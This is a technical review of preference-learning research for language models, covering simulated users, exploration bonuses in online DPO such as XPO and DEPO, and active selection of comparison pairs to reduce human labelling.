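A simulator can be unrealistic and still teach the right lesson, because training depends on differences between responses. Let $Q_{\text{sim}}$ be a response's Q-value with the simulator, $Q_{\text{people}}$ its Q-value with people, and $e$ the first minus the second. The error in comparing two responses is then

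$$\big[Q_{\text{sim}}(a)-Q_{\text{sim}}(a')\big]-\big[Q_{\text{people}}(a)-Q_{\text{people}}(a')\big]=e(a)-e(a').$$

A simulated user who rates every conversation 0.2 too high does no harm, because the error cancels when conversations are compared. A simulated user who always answers questions is more dangerous. In the football example, asking succeeds 90% of the time if the user replies and the model uses the reply well. If half of real users leave when asked, asking succeeds only 45% of the time, which is worse than the 50% from answering at once. Training with the simulator would still favour asking.

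The human studies give some support to the optimistic view. Assistants trained with CollabLLM, Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator or Yu and colleagues' varied simulators all did better with people, and even training with the basic role-player did no measurable harm. *SimulatorArena*, a benchmark of 909 human conversations on maths tutoring and document writing, also found that simulators given profiles of individual users rated assistants much as people did. However, a simulator that agrees with people about existing assistants may not agree with them about one trained over thousands of conversations to do well with that simulator.

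Training only on stored conversations would avoid the simulator but bring back the problem of covariate shift. A compromise suggested by Suh and colleagues is to start from part of a real conversation and simulate only a few turns. Suppose that, whatever has come before, the probabilities of the simulator's replies differ from those of real users by at most 10% in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any set of replies). For a score between 0 and 1, the expected result after $n$ replies can then be wrong by at most

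$$1-(1-0.1)^n.$$

This is 0.19 for two replies and 0.61 for nine. These are worst cases, but they show why short simulations are safer. However, short simulations give less credit to a clarifying question whose benefit comes late. Suh and colleagues note this drawback and a second problem, which short simulations reduce but don't eliminate. As the assistant changes, it may lead the simulator into conversations unlike any in the simulator's training data. Retraining the simulator on new human conversations would help, but would require collecting them.

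### Testing whether the gains carry over

The most useful experiment would compare four assistants built from the same model: the untrained original, one trained on stored human conversations, one trained with a role-playing simulator and one trained with a fine-tuned simulator. The three trained versions should use the same reward and the same amount of computing. Each participant would bring a task of their own, use one randomly chosen assistant from start to finish without knowing which, and then report whether they got what they needed. Simulated users would answer the same question after their own conversations, which would allow a direct calculation:

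$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{\text{gain over the original model with people}}{\text{gain over the original model with the training simulator}}.$$

A value near 1 would mean that gains with simulated users closely match gains with real people. A value that falls as training continues would show that the assistant is learning more of the simulator's quirks, so the team should test several checkpoints. Detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% takes about 385 people per assistant by the earlier sample-size formula, or 1,540 to test one checkpoint of each of the four assistants. At $10 per conversation, this would cost about $15,400. Detecting a rise to only 55% would take about 6,240 people and cost $62,400.

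The same participants could test the simulator's look-ahead without anyone having to go back. At one turn in each live conversation, the assistant would generate two replies, have the simulator estimate which leads to a better ending, and then send one at random. Random choice makes the two groups of conversations comparable on average, even though each conversation has only one ending. If replies the simulator favours by ten points do not lead to better endings with people, its errors are not cancelling out. The study should report results for clarifying questions separately, because a simulator that always answers them is most likely to be wrong there.

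## Why is sampling from the current model not enough exploration?

A judge can prefer a good response only if the model produces it, so even single-turn training depends on where the responses come from. They may come from a fixed dataset. In passive exploration, the current model generates new responses and a judge labels them, so all the variety comes from the model's randomness. Directed exploration steers the model towards responses that the existing labels give little information about, usually by adding a bonus to the training loss.

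### How much coverage does training need?

One measure of coverage compares a policy $\pi$ with the reference policy:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A value of 1 means the two policies are identical. A large value means $\pi$ gives some response far more often than the reference policy, which rarely gives it. If the best policy gives a response half the time and the reference policy gives it once in a thousand samples, the ratio is at least 500.

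*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO on a fixed dataset needs a limit on this ratio for every policy that training could produce, a condition known as global coverage. Suppose the dataset compares responses A and B but never includes C, because the reference policy never writes C. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of A and B relative to each other. A policy that writes A 73% of the time and B 27% therefore has the same loss as one that writes A 0.73% of the time, B 0.27% and C 99%. However, the second policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite.

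Reinforcement learning against a reward model avoids this failure because it samples responses during training, so the KL penalty applies as soon as the policy starts to write C. Song and colleagues show that such methods need good coverage only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference policy. This condition is weaker, but it can still fail badly, because a policy within a divergence of 1 can give a response 10% of the time even if the reference policy gives it about 22,000 times less often.

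The reinforcement learning methods in that analysis generate new responses but score them with a reward model fitted to old labels. Passive exploration also collects new labels, which can correct mistakes about the responses the policy currently favours, but it cannot get labels for responses the policy never generates.

### How long can passive exploration fail?

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that passive exploration can fail for a very long time when $\beta$ is small. They analyse online DPO, which in each round samples two responses from the current policy, gets a label for the pair, and minimises the DPO loss on all the pairs so far.

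Their example has one prompt and two possible responses. Response $a$ scores 1 and response $b$ scores ½. The reference policy gives $a$ with probability $\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, and training can choose only between the reference policy and the best policy. If both samples are $b$, the pair carries no information. The log-ratios cancel, the loss is the same for both policies, and training can stay at the reference policy. The chance of seeing nothing but $b$ for $T$ rounds is

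$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2T} \approx e^{-2\varepsilon T},$$

which is about 37% when $T = 1/(2\varepsilon) = \tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$. So there is a substantial chance that online DPO remains at least 1/8 of a point short of the optimum for that many rounds. The formula gives 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$, 259 at $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

A small $\beta$ causes this because it makes very rare responses worth finding. In the example with $\beta = 0.02$, the reference policy gives $a$ 0.19% of the time, but the best policy gives it almost always, and never finding it lowers the objective by 0.37 points. With the same reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would give $a$ only 22% of the time, and never finding it would lower the objective by about 0.02 points. The best policy favors a response that is half a point better if the reference policy gives it more than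 about 0.7% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$, or more than once in 72 billion samples when $\beta = 0.02$. The penalty hardly discourages a search for such responses, but waiting to sample one by chance takes exponentially longer.

The proof requires $\beta$ to be below about 0.087, so it does not cover the common setting of 0.1 when scores lie between 0 and 1. But the effect of $\beta$ depends on its size relative to the range of the scores. If scores run from 0 to 5, a $\beta$ of 0.1 has the same effect as 0.02 in the example.

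This is a worst case with only two policies to choose from. In a real language model, training on one response also changes the probabilities of others, which may lead the model to sample a good response sooner. The weakness also extends beyond the Bradley-Terry model. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the standard method for general preferences, which seeks a policy that no other policy beats, can also be inefficient by a factor exponential in $1/\beta$.

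Passive exploration does work when $\beta$ is large enough. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analyse a method that compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy and uses no bonus. They bound its regret, which is the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds:

$$\text{regret} = O\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}\Big),$$

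where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. With scores between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps any two of the policies that training might choose within a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ of each other on every response. A response that matters later therefore keeps appearing now, though perhaps rarely.

That factor is 7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$. With a bonus, the guarantee replaces $e^{2/\beta}\log T$ with a measure of how hard it is to tell the reward functions apart by trying responses one after another. The bonus therefore gives the better guarantee when the penalty is weak, but not when it is strong. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with three prompts and three responses. For language models at $\beta = 0.1$, theory does not settle whether sampling without a bonus is enough, because the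 proof that it fails does not apply and the proof that it succeeds has a factor too large to be useful.

### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Xie and colleagues propose a remedy that changes one line of online DPO. Their algorithm, XPO, starts from the reference policy with no data and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt $x_t$.
2. Sample one response $y_t$ from the current policy and another, $\tilde y_t$, from the reference policy.
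3. Ask the judge which is better and add the labelled pair to the dataset.
4. Choose the next policy by minimising

$$\underbrace{\alpha\sum_{i\le t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)}_{\text{added term}} \;-\; \sum_{i\le t}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\pi(y_i^w)-\ell_\pi(y_i^l)]\big).$$

The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss, where $\ell_\pi(y)$ is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of exploration. After the last round, the algorithm returns whichever of its policies does best on validation data.

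The added term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy typically gives. In the two-response example, suppose both samples in the first round are $b$. The DPO loss is then the same for both policies, but the added term favors the best policy, because the reference policy almost always gives $b$ and the best policy almost never does. XPO therefore switches to the best policy after one round. With $\beta = 0.02$, online DPO might take 259 rounds or more.

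Pushing probability away from familiar responses is a form of optimism, which means acting on the most favourable view that fits the data. In the formula behind DPO, the reward of a response equals $\beta$ times its log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the highest value any policy can achieve on the prompt. The reward of $\tilde y$ is fixed, so a policy that makes $\tilde y$ less likely implies a higher achievable value. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the added term selects one that implies better responses than the usual ones exist. The model has found a better policy if they do exist; otherwise, the next comparisons show the error and the DPO loss corrects it.

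Real models have countless alternatives to a familiar response, and most of them are bad. The guarantee for XPO therefore depends on how varied the candidate policies are. Xie and colleagues measure this with coverability,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\max_{\pi,\,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where $\mu$ can be any distribution over responses. Coverage asks whether the reference policy assigns enough probability to what other policies do, whereas coverability asks whether any single distribution could. In the two-response example, an even mix of the two policies gives a coverability of at most 2, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

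If the best policy is among the candidates, then after $T$ rounds XPO's shortfall is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

$R$ is the range of the scores, $V$ limits the size of $\beta$ times the log-ratios, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the shortfall, and the bound no longer has a factor exponential in $1/\beta$. But it is exponential in the range of scores: $e^{2R}$ is about 7 when $R = 1$ and about 22,000 when $R = 5$. Nobody knows the coverability of a large language model. The theorem also assumes that a loss is minimised exactly, which gets harder as $\beta$ shrinks, and that replies are deterministic if there are several turns.

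The paper's experiment departed from the theory by using three rounds with a large batch of pairs in each, setting $\beta$ to 0.1, and turning off the added term in the last round. It also drew both responses from the current policy, although Xie and colleagues warn that this can prevent adequate exploration when $\beta$ is small. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, against 27.3% for online DPO. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts, it scored 27.2% against 24.9%. Its accuracy on grade-school maths was three points higher than online DPO's.

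Xie and colleagues caution that win rates on the chat benchmarks can differ by three to four points between random seeds, so the chat gains could be due to chance. A cruder approach, which samples eight responses per prompt and trains on the best paired with the worst, was also competitive. It scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval and 23.1% on Arena-Hard, but used four times as many responses.

### Do the bonuses produce optimism?

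Other teams proposed a bonus that acts on the reward model. It favours reward functions that fit the labels and under which the best achievable objective is high. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that under a KL penalty this bonus, as originally formulated, has no effect on the resulting policies.

Adding the same amount to every response's score changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the best policy, which is the property that makes DPO possible and also explains this failure. The addition does raise the highest achievable value of the objective, $\beta\log Z(x)$, by that amount. Training can therefore increase the bonus by raising all the scores, without making any new response more likely. For several other penalties on distance from the reference policy, Li and colleagues show that the bonus is harmful, because it shifts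 the policy back towards responses the reference policy already gives often.

This criticism does not apply to XPO's algorithm, because its added term uses the policy's probabilities, which stay the same when all the scores shift. Li and colleagues accept that the practical versions of earlier methods avoid the problem, and they treat XPO as a special case of their method, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB). GEB averages a function of the policy's probability over typical responses, and the function must fall as the probability rises. With a KL penalty, they tested $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$. In practice, they apply the bonus only to rejected responses so that it does not lower the probability of preferred ones.

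A separate line of work estimates directly how unfamiliar a response is. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, give each response a bonus of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}},$$

where $N(x,y)$ is how often it has appeared before and $\lambda$ is a small constant. A response seen once gets a bonus of about 1, and one seen 100 times gets about 0.1.

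Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so their method, COPO, uses a small neural network to estimate the count. Each time a response appears, the algorithm flips a set of coins, records the results as +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict them from the language model's hidden state. Coin flips are unpredictable, so the network's best prediction for a response seen $m$ times is the average of its $m$ results. The square of that average is $1/m$ in expectation, so its inverse estimates the count. Similar responses have similar hidden states, so they can share a count.

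When Zephyr-7B was trained with COPO, its average answer grew from 1,655 to 1,739 characters between the second and third rounds, and its length-adjusted win rate slipped from 27.2% to 26.9%. Bai and colleagues suggest that the count-based bonus has the side effect of encouraging longer answers, because they tend to be new.

### Data-dependent exploration and preference regret

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure unfamiliarity for pairs of responses. Their method, DEPO, represents each pair by a vector $\psi$, the difference between the two responses' average hidden states, compressed to 512 numbers. The bonus after $t$ comparisons is

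$$b_t = c_t\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s\le t}\psi_s\psi_s^\top,$$

where $c_t$ sets its scale. The matrix $V_t$ records which directions past comparisons have covered, so the bonus is large for a pair that differs in a new way. If every pair had a direction of its own, the formula would reduce to the bonus based on counts. DEPO adds $b_t$ to the estimated score gap to get an optimistic chance of winning. If the estimate is a tie and the bonus is 1, for example, that chance rises from 50% to 73%.

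Following an earlier method called POPO, Zhang and colleagues also change what counts as a loss. Instead of adding up missing score, preference regret adds up missing wins:

$$R_{\text{pref}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[P(y^*\succ y'_t) - P(y_t\succ y'_t)\big].$$

Here $y^*$ comes from the best policy, $y_t$ from the current one, and $y'_t$ from the opponent's policy. Suppose the best policy wins 99% of comparisons against the opponent and the current one wins 98%. The preference regret is 0.01 per round, but the gap in score under the Bradley-Terry model is 0.7. Preference regret therefore leaves out most differences between responses that both beat the opponent easily. POPO uses it to avoid bounds that, like XPO's, grow exponentially with the range of scores.

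DEPO's own bounds bring back a factor exponential in the scale of the scores. Its main theoretical result also never improves on its worst-case bound, apart from constants and logarithms. In the worst case, regret grows as $d\sqrt{T}$, where $d$ is the dimension of $\psi$. If the comparisons have an average squared spread of at least $\kappa$ in every direction, the bound becomes $\sqrt{dT/\kappa}$ plus a term that does not grow with $T$, which Zhang and colleagues present as an improvement. But the theorem assumes that $\psi$ has norm at most 1, so its average squared spread, summed over all $d$ directions, is at most 1. That makes $\kappa$ at most $1/d$, and $\sqrt{dT/\kappa}$ is then at least $d\sqrt{T}$. The case for DEPO therefore has to rest on experiments.

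### What the experiments found

Each of the four teams trained for three rounds and compared its method with online DPO or a close variant. The first five rows show AlpacaEval 2.0 scores after the last round. The maths row shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct, averaged over three benchmarks. The code row shows the first-attempt success rate on medium-difficulty problems.

| Test | Online DPO | XPO | Team's newer bonus |
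|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Xie and colleagues | 27.3% | 29.4% | – |
| Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues | 25.7% | – | 24.9–28.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, Bai and colleagues | 22.2% | – | 26.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Bai and colleagues | 33.2% | – | 35.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, Zhang and colleagues | 36.1% | 38.2% | 41.6% |
| Hard maths, Qwen2.5-7B, Li and colleagues | 56.9% | – | 61.9–62.8% |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Zhang and colleagues | 14.5% | 15.2% | 18.8% |

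Exploration bonuses usually improve chat scores by two to five points. Zhang and colleagues' result is the most convincing because they report an uncertainty of about 0.6 points on each score. The difference was much smaller in their other chat comparison, which used AlpacaEval prompts and the reward model from training as the judge. DEPO beat the starting model 92.8% of the time, and online DPO beat it 91.2% of the time.

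The maths test comes closest to the situation the theory describes. Li and colleagues took 17,000 problems and removed the 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, leaving those it seldom answered correctly. All three versions of GEB beat DPO by five to six points on average. The gain was about three points on the easiest benchmark, MATH-500, and five to eight on the two harder ones. Because a program checked the answers, this is evidence about finding rare correct solutions, not responses that people would prefer.

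Sampling one response from the reference policy, as XPO's theory recommends, did not help in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that drawing both samples from DEPO's current policy gave an average reward of 0.21, while pairing a sample from the previous round's policy with one from the original model gave −2.63. The win rates were close, at 92.5% and 91.7%. As the policy improves, the original model probably becomes too easy to beat for the comparison to be informative. The theory addresses the case where the policy has not yet found good responses, which may never arise in three rounds at moderate $\beta$.

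### Do strong models already cover the good responses?

If a model already gives good responses fairly often, passive exploration will find them and an exploration bonus adds little. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides evidence for this from Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models. Before any fine-tuning, the base model solved 56% of grade-school maths problems in one attempt. With 16 attempts it solved at least 94%, about as many as the fully trained versions. On such problems, training mainly has to make the model more reliable at something it can already do.

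But models usually learn to imitate example answers before preference training, and this imitation step can remove much of the variety in their answers. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows changes as percentages of the base model's diversity. "Think" models reason at length before answering, "Instruct" models answer directly, and "RL-Zero" models skip imitation and DPO.

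| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Imitation therefore reduced diversity more than preference training did in both Think and Instruct. Its effect was largest in Think, whose examples came from only two teacher models. DPO removed little diversity from Think, perhaps because little was left, but in Instruct it removed almost a quarter of the base model's diversity. The comparison does not isolate the cause of this difference, because the two versions used different data and Instruct began from the Think model's imitation stage. The RL-Zero models, which skipped imitation and DPO, preserved diversity but solved only 49–61% of the grade-school problems in one attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

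By another measure, 16 answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones, and 16 from the final models to about 1.8. A model learns almost nothing from comparing near-duplicates, as with the pairs in which both responses were $b$. Raising the sampling temperature may not solve this, because earlier work cited by Karouzos and colleagues shows that it cannot recover variety lost in training. XPO's samples from the reference policy cannot recover that variety either when the reference policy is the narrowed model.

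Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, which means nearly all of it came from removing wrong programs. On maths, 57–64% of the loss remained, and on tests of following precise instructions, 83% did. The objection is therefore strong for short programs and weaker where many different answers are acceptable.

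Sampling from the current model is weakest as exploration for open-ended requests, where preference learning matters most and no test can show whether the samples include a near-optimal answer. In creative writing, the number of distinct stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 after training, while an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. That win rate compares typical stories, but exploration depends on the best ones. A better test would have people compare the best of several hundred stories from each model. If the base model's best story won often, training would have made some of the most valuable responses harder to find.

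## How much human labelling can directed exploration save?

Exploration bonuses change which responses a model writes, while active preference learning chooses which of the model's responses to show a judge. The choice matters because a person may spend as long labelling a useless pair as a useful one. At one minute per comparison, 200,000 labels take about 3,300 hours.

The largest claimed saving comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the result of conventional training on 200,000. They project a thousandfold saving at a million choices. All the choices they used came from a reward model rather than from people.

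### Choosing the most disputed pair

For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 extra heads, small networks that each turn the main network's output into a score. Each head adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trained one. Training makes the heads agree on responses like those already compared, but the random networks keep their scores different on unfamiliar ones. Their disagreement therefore roughly measures what the reward model has yet to learn. The heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

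The algorithm sends the judge the pair whose predicted result varies most across the heads:

$$\arg\max_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{Var}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r_z(x,y)-r_z(x,y')\big)\big],\qquad z=1,\ldots,100,$$

where $r_z$ is the score from head $z$. Suppose half the heads give the first response a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50% and the variance is 0.16. One label gives about half a bit of information about which half is right. If every head predicts 50%, the average is the same but the variance is zero. The heads then agree that the choice is a coin flip, so the label cannot help decide between them. A reward model with only one head would predict 50% in both cases.

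In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify the sentiment of a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce and celery. The least informative pair of responses, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", differed only in wording. The most informative pair, "positive" and "Neutral.", gave different answers. The heads had not yet been trained on any labels when the team picked these pairs, so the example shows that even untrained heads can detect a difference in meaning, but not that they had learned which differences matter to a judge.

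### Frequent updates and a small nudge

The algorithm updates the reward model and then the policy after every 64 choices. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the main part of the policy update is

$$\Big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $p$ is the reward model's prediction and the gradient $\nabla\log\pi$ is the direction that makes $y$ more likely. A penalty with weight $\beta$ also keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent versions instead of a fixed reference policy.

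Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number $\epsilon$ an affirmative nudge. Without it, the win rate rose and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a worse model. They demonstrate the nudge's effect without explaining it, but the formula suggests a reason. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so a predicted 73% chance of winning gives signals of +0.23 and −0.23. These widen the gap between the two responses, but they can also make both less likely and shift probability to text that no judge has seen. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the signals become +0.24 and −0.22, which adds a slight push towards both responses.

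The policy also learns from pairs that the judge never sees. The algorithm pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, does the same for 64 new prompts, and uses the reward model's predictions as labels. Each choice the judge makes can therefore affect many updates. The team's best version without a reward model improved somewhat on conventional training but was not competitive with the online method that used one.

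### A tenfold saving in simulation

The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on example answers. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, science and other subjects, with one comparison per prompt. The simulated judge was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It converted its scores for the two responses into a Bradley-Terry probability and sampled its preference from that probability. The same judge then compared the trained model with the original on 1,000 new prompts.

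The team compared four methods:

| Method | Source of the responses | Frequency of updates | Pair sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all the choices | Random |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | Every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online | Current model | Every 64 choices | Random pair from 16 |
| Information-directed | Current model | Every 64 choices | Most disputed pair from 16 |

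The tenfold saving compares the first row with the last, so it measures the combined effect of all the changes. The last two rows come close to isolating the effect of uncertainty because they differ mainly in how pairs are chosen, although the information-directed method also has a larger main head, which did not help the other methods. The step from offline to online is harder to interpret because it combines fresh responses, frequent updates, the nudge and the extra high-against-low pairs.

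Asghari and colleagues credit both online learning and uncertainty with very large gains, but they show the separate results only as curves. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, interprets the curves as showing that periodic and online training help but do not close the gap. Uncertainty therefore seems to contribute a substantial part of the saving, but the paper does not quantify its share.

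An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers better isolates the effect of choosing which responses to compare, because the language model never changed. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each prompt and trained only a reward model, which picked the best response at test time. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, draws two heads at random from an ensemble of ten and compares the response each scores highest. It needed about a tenth as many simulated choices to match the performance of random pairs after 30,000. A method that favoured high predicted scores but ignored uncertainty also beat random pairs, though by much less.

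In the 2024 results, choosing the most uncertain pair worked very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the rule kept selecting responses that earlier choices had already shown to be poor. Yet the 2026 algorithm uses this rule. It may work better there because the policy improves during training and stops writing many of the poor responses, but the 2026 paper does not compare the two rules.

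### The thousandfold projection

To project the saving, Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ choices with the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}.$$

The fitted number $a$ is where the curve crosses 50%, and $b$ sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. Let $n_{\text{off}}$ be the number of offline choices that gives the same win rate as $n$ choices with the new algorithm. Setting the two curves equal gives a gain of

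$$G(n)=\frac{n_{\text{off}}}{n}\;\propto\;n^{\,b_{\text{on}}/b_{\text{off}}-1},$$

where $b_{\text{on}}$ belongs to the new algorithm and $b_{\text{off}}$ to offline training. With equal exponents, a tenfold gain would stay tenfold at any scale. For the gain to rise from 10 to 1,000 while the number of choices rises from 20,000 to a million, the exponents must satisfy

$$\frac{b_{\text{on}}}{b_{\text{off}}}=1+\frac{\log 100}{\log 50}\approx 2.2.$$

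This ratio is inferred from the projected gains, which are themselves extrapolated. The projection also depends heavily on the ratio. With the same tenfold gain at 20,000 choices, a ratio of 2 would give a 500-fold gain at a million choices, and a ratio of 1.5 would give about a 70-fold gain. A 1,000-fold gain at a million choices means that offline training would need a billion choices to match it, 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment.

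The curve also depends on the assumption that both methods approach a 100% win rate. In the 2024 experiments, every method's curve appeared to level off, and Dwaracherla and colleagues pointed to the limited capacity of the reward model. If offline training levels off at 80%, no number of labels will take it to 85%, and the gain at that level is infinite. The ratio is then a poor measure of how much better the final model is.

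A real tenfold saving in labels can correspond to only a modest improvement in quality. Suppose offline training wins 70% of comparisons after 200,000 choices and its curve has an exponent of 0.1. It would then win 62% after 20,000. A method that wins 70% after 20,000 choices needs a tenth of the labels to match offline training's 70%, but its win rate is only eight points higher than offline training's when both use 20,000 choices.

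### Savings with other methods

Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work reported two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts. They include the 2024 experiment in that work, although it reported a tenfold saving. Such figures are hard to compare because they depend on the baseline and on the win rate at which researchers measure them. Offline training, for example, is easier to beat than online DPO.

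The closest follow-up, *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), chooses prompts as well as pairs. An ensemble of reward models votes for the best of 20 responses to each prompt. If the votes are split, the judge compares two of the responses. If the ensemble mostly agrees, it supplies the label. These synthetic labels train the policy but never the reward models, which would otherwise learn from their own predictions.

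For pairs that go to the judge, AERO largely follows SEA, the method from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024). A randomly drawn reward model picks the first response, and the second is the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. SEA chooses the second response this way only for paid labelling. In a live service, where users have to read both responses, it draws another reward model to pick the second.

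The table gives final length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the number of labels in brackets.

| Starting model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO thus matched or beat online DPO with about half the labels. On the 8B model, it passed online DPO's final score after 6,600 labels, nearly six times fewer than online DPO used, but this was a single run. Part of the gain comes from the synthetic labels, which online DPO lacks. Singhal and colleagues therefore tested a version that sent the same share of prompts to the judge at random. On the 1B model, this version had a lower average win rate than AERO at every label budget they compared, which is good evidence that the ensemble's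 disagreement itself helps.

Uncertain pairs can be a poor choice when the policy trains on them directly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) chose pairs from the responses of 30 language models, had another model label them, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. Random pairs raised the trained model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.6 points, the most uncertain pairs by only 1.6, and pairs with a large predicted gap in quality by about 12. The model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these large-gap pairs than with 60,000 random ones.

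This need not contradict the DeepMind result. A reward model can learn a lot from a disputed pair even if both responses are good, but training on that pair with DPO makes one of the good responses less likely. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm collects labels on disputed pairs and also trains the policy on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses, so it may get the benefit of both.

Another study, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found almost no benefit from active selection over random choice in online DPO. Across several judges and models of up to 7 billion parameters, win rates hardly differed, although each cycle of active selection and training took about 20 times as long. Active selection did prevent some runs on a 2-billion-parameter model from losing general ability, but stronger models benefited much less. The method selects prompts for which the policy's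 responses are unpredictable, then response pairs with a large gap in implied reward. The result shows that selecting by a plausible measure of uncertainty may not reduce labelling. It is weak evidence against using an ensemble's disagreement, because a model can write many different answers to a prompt even when its reward model accurately predicts which ones people prefer.

The theory is also still developing. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that the classical criteria for designing experiments, which many active methods borrow, do not suit preference learning. They prove a bound on the number of labels an alternative method needs, and the bound depends on how difficult the problem is.

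### Would people's choices give the same saving?

The DeepMind experiment cannot show how much human labelling directed exploration saves, because the same fixed reward model supplied the choices and judged the results. An algorithm that learned the reward model's biases faster would also have scored higher. The simulated choices do reproduce some of the noise in human choices. In the similar 2024 simulator, two labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time. But the simulated choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the learning algorithm assumes, while real people can have cyclic preferences or apply different standards.

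Labelling time may also fall by less than the number of labels. In another of the paper's examples, a question about a historical order on gold, the least informative pair was two nearly identical sentences and the most informative was two explanations several paragraphs long. If chosen pairs take three times as long to judge as random ones, collecting a tenth as many labels cuts labelling time only about threefold.

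Frequent updates also add waiting time. With 64 choices per update, 20,000 choices need about 313 rounds. If people take ten minutes to complete each round, the waiting adds up to 52 hours, and a million choices would take more than 100 days. Larger batches would reduce the delay, but people would then be labelling outputs from an older policy.

Nobody appears to have replicated the result or tested the algorithm with human raters. An exact replication would be difficult because the prompts are internal to Google, and Asghari and colleagues say they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce their results. Existing human datasets can't replace new labelling because, as *ActiveDPO* (2025) points out, an updated model writes new responses that have no human labels. Singhal and colleagues also used a reward model as the judge, in their case a deterministic one, and leave human feedback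 to future work. Testing the tenfold claim would be affordable, since the new algorithm needs only about 20,000 human choices, or about 330 hours at a minute each. Comparing it with online training on random pairs would double the labelling but show how much of the saving comes from choosing pairs by uncertainty.

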